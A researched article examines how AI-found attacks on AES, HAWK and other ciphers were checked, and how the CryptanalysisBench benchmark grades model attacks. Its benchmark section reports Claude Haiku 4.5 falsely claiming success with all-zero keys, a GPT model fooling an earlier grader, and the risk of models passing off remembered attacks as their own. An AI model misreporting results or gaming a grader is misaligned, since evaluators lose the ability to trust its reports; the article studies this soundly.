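None of the other tests could have caught this defect. It doesn't stop the right guess from matching, so the attack would have recovered planted keys as reliably as before. With 17 million decoys, even an 85-bit fingerprint would almost never produce a false match. The test on the small cipher could not have shown the defect either, because the first kind of fingerprint has only 24 bits there, far too few for a table of 71 billion entries, so Nasr and Carlini had to use the second kind.

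A sample of one million random collections would have been too small to reveal the worst of the defect. It would have contained only about 500 billion pairs, and even with the defect, the expected number agreeing on seven bytes would have been 0.014. The checker would almost certainly have seen none, just as with a healthy fingerprint. With 3 billion collections, Nasr and Carlini saw about 130,000 such pairs, compared with the 64 expected by chance.

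Stopping at six bytes would have been just as misleading. The checker would have found a loss of about three bits and might have assumed that the remaining bytes added no further loss, which would have given an estimate of about 93 bits, above the 91-bit minimum. The loss that takes the fingerprint below the minimum comes entirely from the seventh byte.

Nasr and Carlini give the defect as one reason for using the second kind of fingerprint in their final estimate of the work required and in both end-to-end tests. The defect also affects the 2^91.4 total that they recommend to sceptical readers, because they derived it using the first kind. The second kind gives 2^91.3 with equally simple bookkeeping, so the recommended figure still holds.

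The second kind of fingerprint shows no similar drop in its first seven bytes. But this method can measure only about seven bytes of a fingerprint that has no drop, so it would have missed one at the ninth or tenth byte. There is no known reason to expect a later drop, since the second kind is cut from a rearranged string of bits and does not consist of ratios with shared factors. It could also lose about ten bits before falling to the 91-bit minimum. Still, the first kind also showed no problem until somebody measured its other version.

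### Wrong guesses on real AES

The 3 billion collections were random bytes, not AES output. The attack relies on the heuristic assumption that a wrong key guess produces data that look just as random, which Nasr and Carlini tested separately. They fixed one AES key and gave the program the right values for everything except four key bytes at the bottom of the cipher. When they tried all 2^32 possibilities for those four bytes, only the right one matched.

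As in the planted-key test, the absence of other exact matches means little, because a single table entry would hardly ever match by accident. The partial matches are more informative. Among more than 4 billion wrong guesses, the three closest matched the right fingerprint on five of its 12 bytes, and 3.07 such guesses were expected by chance. For the second kind of fingerprint, tested with a fresh key, three wrong guesses matched on five of 13 bytes, and 4.1 were expected. So wrong guesses look random at least up to five-byte matches.

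Nasr and Carlini designed this test well. The wrong guesses are otherwise correct, so any leftover similarity to the true answer should be strongest here. Even the 1,020 guesses with only one wrong byte never matched the true fingerprint in more than one place. But they ran this test with only one key for each kind of fingerprint. Four billion guesses provide a lot of evidence about that key, but very little about whether some other keys behave differently.

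The strongest test with real AES data appears in only one sentence, in the paper's last appendix. Nasr and Carlini built 2^36 entries of the real table and found no duplicates. They then looked up 2^34 real wrong candidates, which amounts to 2^70 comparisons with the table entries, and found no match.

If something has not happened in n independent tries, its rate is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence. The table applies this common rule of thumb to exact matches to help compare the tests.

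| Test on real AES | Wrong comparisons | Highest false-match rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| All guesses of four bytes, one key | about 2^33 | about 2^-31 |
| Fifty planted keys with decoys | about 2^45 | about 2^-43 |
| Partial table | 2^70 | about 2^-68 |
| Rate the attack needs | – | 2^-91 to 2^-97 |

The partial table is by far the best of the three, but it still leaves a gap of 23 to 29 bits. The coincidence counts and the partial matches have to bridge that gap by extrapolation.

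A direct test may be feasible, though. The test would check every candidate against every entry, so the number of comparisons is the product of the two counts. About 90 trillion entries and as many candidates would be enough to test the 91-bit minimum. At the speeds that Nasr and Carlini measured, computing them would take one ordinary processor core about a year. The fingerprints would fill about a petabyte, and searching them would add to the work. Testing the stricter 97-bit figure would take about eight times as much computation and storage. This is expensive for a check, but it takes far less work than 2^89 encryptions, and a laboratory that spent $100,000 on finding the attack could probably consider it.

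### What the Lean proof covers

Nasr and Carlini also supply a proof, checked with the proof assistant Lean, about 255 bytes drawn uniformly at random. For any set of T fingerprints, the chance that these bytes produce one of them is at most T × 2^-200. With 2^89 stored fingerprints and 2^88 lookups, the expected number of false matches would be at most 2^-23, so there would almost certainly be none.

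The paper gives two reasons why that bound doesn't apply to the attack as designed. First, the theorem covers the complete fingerprint, derived from all 256 bits, but the table stores only the first 13 bytes. The proof therefore can't rule out a defect like the one in the seventh byte, where part of what the attacker keeps repeats the rest. Second, the proof assumes that the 255 bytes are random, as the papers of 2010 and 2013 did. A checker would want to know whether wrong guesses in AES produce such bytes, but the theorem doesn't involve AES and holds for any field with 256 elements.

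Nasr and Carlini write, "We cannot directly prove the property that we actually need." They did prove that the complete fingerprint doesn't send an unexpectedly large share of random collections to the same result. Such a flaw would ruin the attack no matter how many bytes the table stored. The printed theorem covers only the version without the added zero, although the outlined proof looks as if it would carry over to the version with it.

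Readers could easily think the Lean proof establishes more than it does. In an overview near the start of the paper, Nasr and Carlini present it as showing that the attack will reject wrong keys with high probability, and they explain only later why the proof doesn't show this. The walkthrough *An improved attack on 7-round AES* describes the theorem as a check of the core bridge identity, the formula that links g and d, but the printed theorem does not contain that formula.

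### Who did the checking

Nasr and Carlini designed the tests but had a language model carry them out, so the evidence for the attack comes partly from the same kind of source as the attack. If the model misunderstood some detail of the 2013 method, it could have made the same mistake in both the attack and the program that tests it. The planted-key test is especially vulnerable to error because the test program contains the key. A bug that leaked some information about the key to the attack code would produce 50 successes out of 50. Nasr and Carlini write that they do not consult the key after building the messages, and others can check this in their published code.

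The paper describes some safeguards against shared mistakes. Two independent implementations agreed on the special cases in the fingerprint calculation over samples of 10 million to 100 million collections. The rarest of these cases should occur about once in 17 million collections. The programs for the timing comparison also had to reproduce the cipher's true internal values bit for bit. The paper doesn't mention a second, independently written version of the whole planted-key test.

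According to the paper, the model took tens of hours to produce the core idea and the researchers took hundreds of hours to validate the result, a ratio of roughly one to ten. In calendar time, the ratio was only about one to four. Neither ratio measures checking alone, because the researchers were also learning the field and preparing the paper. Nasr and Carlini think they could have produced the paper about ten times faster if software could confirm an attack's correctness without running it.

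Six cryptographers commented on an early draft. Patrick Derbez and Jérémy Jean are two of the three people behind the 2013 attack, and Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir wrote the 2010 paper it builds on. The sixth was Eyal Ronen. Few people are better placed to notice a misuse of the earlier work. However, the paper thanks them only for comments, which could mean anything from a careful check to a quick reading. Anthropic says more generally that it consulted academics to confirm that its findings were valid.

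The published reasoning is less useful as evidence of correctness. Anthropic's *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* covers only the run in which the idea for the bridge first appeared. It omits the many later runs that refined the idea and validated the results, so readers can't see how the model arrived at the later savings or checked them.

Two days after the announcement, *An improved attack on 7-round AES* pointed out that the paper was a technical report that had not been peer reviewed and that broad independent scrutiny had only just begun. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of the tests or a correction to them. The August list by Sun and colleagues omits the Mythos result, but it also omits the cross-ratio improvement, which one of them, Eik List, had worked on, so the omission is not a sign of doubt.

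Some cryptographers prefer to avoid claims that need this much checking. In *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) report that models doing purely theoretical work routinely miscount quantities and overlook boundary conditions, leaving people to audit dozens of pages of algebra. They used AI agents to attack weakened hash functions, and their paper claims only 13 results, with examples anyone can check in under a tenth of a second. One example is two different messages with the same hash under six rounds of a smaller version of the function inside SHA-3, solving a public challenge open since 2011. They keep their theoretical estimates of the computing resources needed for larger versions in a separate archive.

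Liu and colleagues also try to prevent shared mistakes. Reviewing agents never see the discussion that led to a claim and cannot import the other agents' code, so they have to rebuild the cipher and the checks from the specification. A second planted-key program written under those rules would address much of the worry about the AES tests.

They are more optimistic about small successes, and think a working attack at one size makes the estimates for the next size up trustworthy because it has tested every count against a real run. The seventh-byte defect is a reason for caution, since the fingerprint that had it was too short to use on the small cipher. Their rule would also have kept the seven-round attack out of their paper, because nobody can run an attack that needs 2^105 messages.

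## HAWK: a full run at small size and an estimate for the rest

The attack on HAWK, which Anthropic announced together with the AES result, can partly meet that standard. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, and Anthropic's researchers recovered working secret keys for its smallest version, HAWK-256, in a few hours on one server. Nobody can do the same for HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, the sizes meant for use, so the evidence for those is a mathematical proof and an estimate of how much computation the attack would need.

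A signature scheme lets the owner of a secret key sign a message so that anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it. Large quantum computers, if built, could break most of the schemes in use today, so in 2022 NIST, the US standards agency, asked for new schemes that would resist such attacks. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists HAWK among the nine schemes still under review that May. HAWK was the only one based on lattices. Its signatures were short, at 555 bytes, and it needed only whole-number arithmetic. NIST's main reservation was about HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions", as a participant quoted in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

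### The hidden grid and its symmetry

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK uses the grid of points with whole-number coordinates, and its public key is a disguised description of that grid. The secret key B is a two-by-two matrix whose entries are polynomials, each with n whole-number coefficients, where n is the number in the version's name. The public key is Q = B†B, where B† is B with its rows and columns swapped and each entry replaced by its complex conjugate. Q encodes the lengths of a set of grid vectors and the angles between them, but not their directions.

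An attacker wins by finding any matrix that gives the same Q, because that matrix will sign messages as well as the original. A claimed key is therefore easy to check by signing a message with it and running the ordinary verification program. The attacker can test every candidate key against the public key, so the hardest problem with the AES attack, showing that it would not accept too many wrong guesses, barely arises here.

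The standard way to look for such a key is lattice reduction, which finds short vectors in a large lattice by repeatedly solving the shortest-vector problem in smaller blocks. The work grows exponentially with block size, doubling about every 3.4 dimensions by one common estimate. HAWK's designers calculated that an attacker would need blocks of dimension 452 for HAWK-512 and 940 for HAWK-1024.

An automorphism maps a lattice onto itself, and every HAWK lattice has a few obvious ones. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew one more could reduce key recovery to a problem of at most half the rank (the lattice's dimension), which would halve the number of security bits. They knew of no such automorphism and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security.

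Claude Mythos Preview found one, which Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe. It comes from an operation called τ that flips the sign of the polynomials' variable, and therefore the sign of every coefficient at an odd power. The attack looks for the matrix

V = B⁻¹ τ(B)

which measures how much τ changes the secret key. Nobody can compute V from this formula without knowing B. But V also satisfies a set of linear equations whose coefficients come entirely from the public key. The whole-number solutions of those equations form a new lattice of rank n, half the rank of the original grid, and V is one of its shortest vectors.

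The attacker builds this lattice and searches for its shortest vectors. For HAWK-512 the lattice has 514 of them, and only V and −V lead to the key. A parity check identifies these two because they are the only shortest vectors that differ from the identity matrix by an even number in every entry. The method of van Gent and Pulles then turns V into a working key.

### A proof that holds at every size

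Straznickas and Weis prove that this procedure works for every HAWK key at every size. The number of steps grows only polynomially with n if the attacker can solve the shortest-vector problem in dimension n/2 + 1. For HAWK-512, that dimension is 257. The best earlier guarantee of this kind, from an algorithm by HAWK co-designer Léo Ducas, needed dimension 513.

The proof uses no heuristic assumptions. A month earlier, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) had announced a much stronger attack in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*. That attack relied on four heuristic assumptions, and within days they had to concede that one of the four was insufficient.

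The proof could easily have gone wrong where it shows that the algorithm makes progress. Ducas had proved that his algorithm makes progress in every round on a plain grid. The new lattice differs from a plain grid in that slightly fewer than half of its perpendicular directions have a spacing √2 times as large as the others, and Straznickas and Weis give a counterexample showing that Ducas's lemma is false there. They prove instead that two consecutive steps together always make progress, because whenever one stalls, the other makes up for it.

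If Straznickas and Weis had just cited Ducas's lemma, their theorem would have had a gap that running their program could not have exposed, because the program finds short vectors with faster heuristic methods instead of his algorithm. A successful run therefore supports the algebra that the program and the theorem share, but somebody has to read the rest of the proof. Straznickas and Weis do not report a version for a proof assistant, though they supply a script that confirms the main statements about the lattice exactly, including the number of shortest vectors, for random keys with n up to 32.

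### Two recovered keys

For HAWK-256, the program lightly reduces the new lattice, then runs a sieve, which combines many vectors to produce shorter ones. The sieve needs to return only two of the 258 shortest vectors. If neither is V or −V, the two returned vectors define a smaller lattice in which V and −V are the shortest vectors, and the program finds them there with little extra work.

Straznickas and Weis tried this on two public keys from HAWK's official key generator, and every attempt succeeded. Two runs on one of the keys produced different matrices, and HAWK's own software accepted signatures made with either. The Hacker News reports an expected time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores.

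Testing only two keys matters much less for HAWK than it would for the AES attack, where two successes would still allow a failure rate of up to 78% by the calculation used for the fifty planted keys. The proof shows that all HAWK keys of a given size lead to lattices of the same shape. A hidden change of coordinates maps each one onto the lattice of the trivial key, so testing another key comes close to repeating the same experiment.

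The same program also recovered keys at four smaller sizes, on a single core and with keys from a reimplemented generator.

| n | Time to recover a key | Processor cores |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.7 seconds | 1 |
| 32 | 1.4 seconds | 1 |
| 64 | 19 seconds | 1 |
| 128 | 8.6 minutes | 1 |
| 256 | about 3.7 hours | 96 |

After these runs, a mistake in the equations is very unlikely, and the proof shows that the equations work the same way at n = 512 and n = 1024. The times are much less helpful for predicting how much computation those sizes would need. Doubling n from 64 to 128 multiplied the time by 27, and doubling it again multiplied the processor time by up to 2,500. The next factor will be larger, but five measurements are too few to estimate it. Straznickas and Weis have not attempted HAWK-512.

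### Pricing the sizes nobody can run

Each published total is the number of logic gates needed to solve one shortest-vector problem, multiplied by the number of times the attack has to solve one. For HAWK-512, one solution takes 2^86 gates and the attack needs at most about four million solutions, so the total is at most 2^108. For HAWK-1024, the total is at most 2^182. The designers had estimated 2^150 for HAWK-512 and 2^288 for HAWK-1024.

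The number of solutions comes from the proof, but the computation needed for each one comes from a model of an idealised sieve, so "at most" is only as reliable as that model. The designers used the same model, so the comparison is reasonable. The comparison is also cautious, because the designers multiplied by a lower limit on the number of solutions an attacker would need, whereas Straznickas and Weis multiplied by an upper limit. That upper limit is probably very loose, because a single sieve was enough for the main step on HAWK-256.

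In Appendix C, Straznickas and Weis drop this caution and estimate how ordinary lattice reduction would perform on the new lattice. They get blocks of dimension 205 for HAWK-512 and 432 for HAWK-1024, and totals of 2^80.8 and 2^146.5. The estimate assumes that the lengths of the vectors in a reduced basis decrease geometrically. On the original HAWK lattice, the formula agrees with the designers' simulations to within about ten dimensions, and an error of that size would change the total by a factor of about five. Straznickas and Weis did not simulate the new lattice, and they write that a simulation would be the proper comparison. Their totals also depend on a shortcut in the last step of the attack, which they do not claim to have proved. Without it, the totals would be 2^85.5 and 2^153.6.

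The HAWK-256 run doesn't test this formula directly, because the formula predicts success with blocks of dimension 92, while the program used blocks of dimension 44 followed by one sieve that went up to dimension 118. It does allow a rough check of the gate counts. If all 96 cores were busy throughout, the run took between 2^51 and 2^52 processor cycles. The recipe in Appendix C gives about 2^51 gates for HAWK-256, but a processor uses far more than one gate per cycle (a single 64-bit addition takes hundreds). So the run needed much more work than the recipe's gate count suggests.

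This is not surprising, since the model leaves out memory access and several known overheads, including a factor of about 32 for sieving in gradually larger dimensions. The designers' totals leave out the same things, so the drop from the old total to the new one is more trustworthy than either total.

The two estimates still give very different running times for HAWK-512. Scaling the measured run by the ratio of the gate counts in Appendix C gives about 400,000 years on the same server, or five months on a million such servers, if they had enough memory. The total of 2^108 gives about 60 million years on the million servers. Almost no one has the resources for even the lower estimate, but it is worrying for a scheme meant to protect signatures for decades.

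### Whether the key strength was cut in half

Anthropic wrote that Mythos had improved the best attack on HAWK, "effectively cutting its key strength in half". Cryptographers measure strength by the exponent of the estimated work, so halving the strength reduces the work by far more than half. For HAWK-512, the estimated work fell by a factor of 2^42, or about four trillion. Whether the exponent was halved depends on the row of the table.

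| Measure | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the shortest-vector problem | 452 to 257 (43% lower) | 940 to 513 (45% lower) |
| Exponent, one solution | 141 to 86 (39% lower) | 278 to 158 (43% lower) |
| Exponent, total with the proved number of solutions | 150 to 108 (28% lower) | 288 to 182 (37% lower) |
| Exponent, total from Appendix C | 150 to 80.8 (46% lower) | 288 to 146.5 (49% lower) |

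The phrase is too strong a summary of the headline totals, because only the speculative totals come close to half. It also describes the limit as n grows, because the old attack's block size approaches n and the new attack's is n/2 + 1.

Anthropic's figures for HAWK-256 are harder to defend. Its announcement put the expected work to recover a key at 2^64 before the attack and said that Mythos had "demonstrated" it to be 2^38. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out that 2^64 does not appear in the paper's table of work estimates. The table does contain 2^38, but as the modelled work to solve one shortest-vector problem under a simpler rule. A single core runs 2^38 cycles in about two minutes, whereas the demonstration took roughly 10,000 times as many cycles.

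### The check on NIST's forum

Weis posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list on 28 July 2026. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells inventories of the cryptography its customers use, reconstructed the timing from the thread and found that a cryptographer replied within about five hours that the result checked out independently. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* identifies him as Daniel Apon. Neither account says whether he worked through the proof, ran the program or did both. The Hacker News looked the next day and found no independent rerun of the HAWK-256 recovery.

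The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the post, but they had had weeks to check the attack because Anthropic sent it to them in June. According to The Hacker News, they confirmed that it roughly halves the block size an attacker needs, and NIST then marked the scheme as withdrawn. Their confirmation is the best evidence that the reduction is correct, because they knew the mathematics as well as anyone and had every reason to want to find a mistake. They could decide to withdraw the scheme without endorsing a particular gate count.

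The designers withdrew HAWK because the obvious repairs would make it uncompetitive. Under the estimate in Appendix C, HAWK-1024 now offers about the strength the designers had claimed for HAWK-512, so users would have to double the size. A participant in the thread had noted that a HAWK-1024 public key and signature together take up about as much space as those of ML-DSA-44, which NIST has already standardised. The designers could also have moved to a number system with no operation like τ, but Straznickas and Weis estimate that a related attack would still work there with blocks about 72% as large as before.

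Ducas maintains that the attack did not completely break HAWK, since a secure version remains possible. "We went one step too far," he said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). In the same article, Van Gent said that his work with Pulles had been one modest step short of an attack. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, likewise notes that the HAWK team knew most of the ingredients well. This familiarity probably helped the designers check the result quickly. It also let them advise on whom to credit for parts of the attack, which no test run would have shown. Straznickas and Weis especially thank them for this feedback.

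In the same thread, Hengyi Luo disclosed another attack on HAWK, developed at nearly the same time. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 had produced it with little human guidance, and the draft is dated 17 July. The attack takes a different mathematical route from Anthropic's and reduces key recovery to finding an approximately shortest vector in dimension 3n/4 + 1, which is 385 for HAWK-512. This result is weaker than Anthropic's, and HAWK's designers were still verifying it when *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* described the thread.

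*Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), a preprint submitted on 30 July, reached the same dimension and supports part of Anthropic's algebra. If complex conjugation replaces τ, as in Anthropic's Appendix C, the resulting lattice has n + 1 short directions and n/2 − 1 longer ones, which is exactly the shape that Mureau and Pellet-Mary derived by another route. But their paper does not check the step with τ, which gives Anthropic's attack its extra advantage.

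Forum participants soon began discussing how to judge future claims. Saarinen argued that AI-assisted attacks should always come with machine-checkable proofs or working demonstrations on scaled-down targets. Apon wanted common rules for judging them, because nobody has the resources to run a separate check on every claim. The HAWK attack already met Saarinen's condition, and it still benefited from weeks of private review by the people best qualified for it. A large number of such claims would overwhelm those reviewers even if each one came with a demonstration.

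### The idea that one worker rejected

Mythos used several copies of itself, called workers, to search for the HAWK attack. The workers could run experiments and send each other messages. One worker rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second found a way to exploit it. The two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked.

The first worker rejected a correct idea, which is a failure of completeness. Such mistakes are hard to count because people check the attacks a model announces but rarely the ideas it rejects. This one was discovered only because another worker had pursued the same idea, and nobody knows how many good ideas Mythos permanently discarded during its 60 hours on HAWK.

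People working on this problem had also overlooked the idea. Straznickas and Weis found that all the earlier attacks of this type they knew of had used complex conjugation and no other operation of its kind. In May, NIST had written that those techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK's number system. The statement described the techniques fairly, and NIST encouraged more analysis of this point, but a reader could easily have taken it as a reason not to pursue the approach.

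How readily a judge should reject an idea depends on the consequences of being wrong. Accepting a bad attack on AES could waste a month of two researchers' time. For HAWK, a bad idea would usually fail on a toy version with n = 16, where the finished program takes less than a second, so a worker loses little by trying an idea that looks infeasible. The human operator, who was not an expert in lattice cryptography, could also rely on a recovered key instead of deciding whether the model's argument sounded right.

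### LEA and Serpent

Anthropic announced two more attacks that run in full, both on reduced-round ciphers: the attack on 13-round LEA and one that recovers the key of Serpent-128 when the cipher is reduced to six of its 32 rounds. The best published attack on six-round Serpent-128 needed more than 2^70 pairs of messages and 2^90 decryptions. Anthropic called its Serpent attack practical but did not say how long it takes or how much data it needs.

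At the end of July 2026, Anthropic had not released a paper on either attack. It wrote that some LEA keys are harder to recover than others, and that it was still working out exactly how many messages the attack needs and how it extends to 14 rounds. The announcement gives the LEA attack's running time as under an hour in one place and, a few sentences later, as "just a few hours" for a random key. The harder keys may explain the difference, but outsiders can't tell without the program or a list of results.

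Anthropic could let others check the LEA attack without revealing how it works. An outsider would choose a secret key, encrypt the messages Anthropic requested, and wait for Anthropic to return the key. The encrypted messages would take up at most about 17 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. One correct key would show that the attack can work, because a 128-bit key is too hard to guess by chance. Repeating the test with a few hundred keys would show how often the attack fails.

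## CryptanalysisBench: grading attacks automatically

A computer can run the kind of test that would settle the LEA claim, from choosing the secret key to checking the answer. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that applies tests like this to 191 cryptographic designs. The Hacker News dates its release to 20 July 2026, eight days before Anthropic announced the AES and HAWK attacks.

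Of the 191 designs, 183 entered one of four NIST competitions, and all of those except AES lost or dropped out. The designs belong to six families: block ciphers such as AES, hash functions, digital signatures, public-key encryption, key encapsulation (which lets two parties agree on a secret key) and authenticated encryption (which hides a message and reveals tampering).

Tier 1 contains 49 designs with known practical attacks. Tier 2 contains 142 designs for which Fluri and colleagues found no published attack fast enough to run within the benchmark's limits. Seven of these, including AES, are production ciphers and also form a challenge set. In this set, the models attack each cipher at about the highest number of rounds for which researchers have published an attack, such as seven rounds for AES. These published attacks all take more than 2^60 steps, too many to run.

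Models also attack three weakened versions of each Tier 2 design, labelled easy, medium and hard. For well-studied ciphers, Fluri and colleagues removed rounds, so the AES versions have four, five and six rounds. For most of the others, they asked Claude Opus 4.8 to propose smaller parameters, targeting 2^30 to 2^40 operations to break the easy version, 2^40 to 2^60 for the medium and 2^60 to 2^80 for the hard.

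### How the grader decides

The model under test receives the design's source code and a tool for sending queries. It works in an isolated container, while a program in another container holds the secret keys and answers only the queries that the rules allow. This separation removes the main worry about the planted-key test for AES, whose test program contained the key.

The model then picks a security game, a contest with an exact rule for winning. Depending on the design, it may have to recover a key, forge an authenticated message, or find two inputs with the same hash. In a distinguishing game, it submits two messages, receives the encryption of one, and has to work out which.

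The model has up to two hours on eight processor cores to submit the name of a game and a script that plays it without help. The grader then starts a new game with fresh secrets and gives the script up to two more hours. If the script returns a key, forgery or collision, the grader checks it directly. Guessing wins a distinguishing game half the time, so the script must win at least 17 out of 20 of those. The model's explanation of its attack doesn't affect the grade.

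A script that guesses at random wins 17 or more games out of 20 about 0.13% of the time. Five models made two runs each on roughly 600 versions of the designs, for a total of about 6,000 runs. If every run had submitted random guesses in a distinguishing game, about eight would have passed. The actual number of lucky passes is presumably much smaller, because many runs involved finding keys, forgeries or collisions, which can't be done by random guessing.

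The grader is less reliable at accepting real weaknesses. An attack that picks the right message 60% of the time would pass the 17-game rule less than 2% of the time, even though cryptographers would regard it as a serious break.

An attack that takes too long fails outright, however good the argument for it. Eight cores can perform perhaps 2^45 AES encryptions in two hours, so the Mythos attack on seven-round AES, which needs more than that, would fail. The HAWK-256 attack works, but it would also fail because it took about 355 core-hours and the grader allows 16.

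The HAWK and AES attacks came from projects separate from CryptanalysisBench, and HAWK is not among the benchmark's 191 designs. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) incorrectly wrote that Anthropic found both weaknesses by testing Mythos Preview on the benchmark.

### The scores of five models

Fluri and colleagues counted a design as broken if either of a model's two runs produced a working attack.

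| Model | Tier 1, of 49 | Easy | Medium | Hard | Full strength | Tier 2 designs broken in any version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 14.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 22.1% | 13.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 19.3% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 7.4% | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 8.9% | 61 |

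The full-strength percentages correspond to six to 12 designs per model. Fluri and colleagues don't give a separate score for the challenge set but describe it as far from solved. They could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the work.

Three of the eight authors work at Anthropic, whose model ranked first. This matters less with automatic grading than it would if the authors had judged each attack themselves. But two of the others, Orr Dunkelman and Eyal Ronen, were also among the six cryptographers who commented on the AES paper, so those two reviewers have worked with Nasr and Carlini, who also co-wrote the benchmark.

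A failure in this table is weak evidence that a model couldn't have found the attack. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, it broke 47 of the Tier 1 designs and 75 of the Tier 2 designs. In Tier 2, it succeeded on 57 tasks that it had failed in two hours. In about 49 of these, it had already found the weakness in the shorter run but ran out of time to write a working program to exploit it. It also failed 12 Tier 2 tasks that it had solved in two hours, which Fluri and colleagues attribute to chance.

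### What the passing attacks had broken

The grader establishes that a script beat a particular program. To find out why, Fluri and colleagues examined the records of the successful runs. At full strength, the five models together broke 14 designs:

| Cause | Designs broken at full strength |
|---|---|
| Flaw in the design | 2 (SpoC and KINDI) |
| Gap in the specification that permits insecure programs | 2 (LIMA and DAGS) |
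| Error in the reference code | 10 |

The code for the hash function Twister, for example, contains a pointer error that makes it skip parts of the message. A correct program for the same design would resist the attack. Fluri and colleagues kept such errors because they couldn't repair and recheck every program, and because a repaired version would differ from the one cryptographers had reviewed. The choice is reasonable, but it makes most of the results in the full-strength column weak evidence about the strength of the designs.

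Weakening the algorithms introduced new errors. In one version of Twister, the reduction cut short the loop that reads the message, so the last part of the message had no effect on the hash. Each model won eight or nine times because of mistakes like this, mostly on easy versions.

These distinctions matter most on the hard versions. Mythos 5 broke about 24 of them, but only about eight through real cryptanalysis. The other four models each broke 10 to 12, but only about one through cryptanalysis. Their scores fall little between medium and hard, partly because a coding error is usually no harder to exploit when the key is longer.

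Most hard versions were also supposed to need at least 2^60 operations, far more than the grader can run, so any success on them means the intended difficulty was wrong for that program. The model may have found a better attack than the estimate allowed for, or it may have found a bug or a bad reduction, and grading can't distinguish these cases.

The grader is very good at rejecting unfounded claims. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model that Fluri and colleagues tested separately, solved none of the Tier 1 tasks. In most of its runs it falsely claimed success, sometimes by submitting a key made entirely of zeros. The instructions may have encouraged false claims, because they told every model that the design could be broken efficiently, which nobody knew to be true for most of Tier 2. Human reviewers could have wasted months checking such claims, but the grader takes at most a few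 hours of computer time to check one. This protection only works if the grading software can't be fooled, and a GPT model fooled it in an earlier version of the benchmark.

The grader also can't distinguish discovered attacks from remembered ones. Every Tier 1 design has a published break, and models were instructed not to recall one. While attacking the cipher Qameleon, Mythos 5 wrote that it "shouldn't recall the known attack but should analyze the code". Fluri and colleagues point out that a model given this instruction might present a remembered attack as one it derived itself.

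CryptanalysisBench used a signature scheme called AIMer as a control, because the efficient attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The attack applies when someone misuses the scheme by combining one secret with many different public values, called IVs. The published method needs as few as 11 IVs, while the best models needed about 25, and none reproduced the published method. This is good evidence that the models worked out their AIMer attacks themselves, but not much evidence that they did so for the other 48 designs.

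The AIMer results also show how erratic the scores can be. Mythos 5 succeeded with 25 IVs and with 150, but failed with unlimited IVs. An attacker can ignore extra IVs, so the unlimited task can't have been harder.

### Confirming the SpoC and KINDI findings

SpoC is an authenticated encryption scheme from NIST's competition for small devices. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 both found an attack that recovers its full 128-bit key after two queries. In the automatic check, the script recovered a fresh key it had no realistic chance of guessing, which is overwhelming evidence that the attack works on the program.

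The check doesn't show whether the fault lies in the design or only in the code. Fluri and colleagues traced the fault to the way SpoC-128 handles empty messages. When there is no message and no accompanying data, the scheme skips a scrambling step it otherwise performs at the start. By combining this with a second query, an attacker can learn the cipher's internal state and work backwards to the key.

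Fluri and colleagues also argue that a design flaw is more likely than a lucky run because two models arrived at the same two queries, but this agreement adds little. Recovering the key had already ruled out luck, and both models had read the same code, so they might well have agreed on a coding error too. All five models solved the same 24 Tier 1 tasks, four of which involved coding errors. The explanation in terms of the design's own rules is much better evidence than the agreement.

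KINDI is a key encapsulation scheme whose designers had published a proof of its security. Schemes of this type usually guard against attacks by re-encrypting the decrypted result and comparing it with the received ciphertext. KINDI's designers left out this step to save time, and justified this with a lemma that only one ciphertext can decrypt to any given key. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts can decrypt to the same key, and used this to recover the secret key.

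A single run can refute the lemma because the lemma is a claim about every ciphertext, so one counterexample is enough. Somebody still has to check that the program follows the specification, since a bug could produce a false counterexample. Failed attacks would not have proved the lemma, no matter how many were run.

Fluri and colleagues describe both findings as new to the best of their knowledge. For SpoC, they compare the attack with those in earlier papers, which either worked only on versions with fewer steps or needed large amounts of data against a smaller variant. They don't report asking the designers of SpoC or KINDI, who might know of earlier work that a literature search would miss. HAWK's designers, for example, advised Anthropic on credit for parts of the attack on HAWK.

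### From small versions to full ones

Success on a weakened version is often a poor guide to success on the full design, because difficulty doesn't rise smoothly. Fluri and colleagues give the best attacks on five, six and seven rounds of AES as roughly 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100 operations. The sixth round multiplies the attacker's work by about 17 million, and the seventh multiplies it by about another 2^60. A model that progresses from breaking five rounds to breaking six may still be far from breaking seven.

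Aumasson expects models to make little progress against the full versions of established ciphers. He argues that the designers removed the mathematical structure that a clever idea could exploit, and that repeating the rounds makes the remaining patterns too weak to use. Researchers have also spent thousands of hours looking for such patterns, mostly without success. This argument is strongest for ciphers like AES. It doesn't apply to most of the public-key designs in the benchmark, which need mathematical structure to work.

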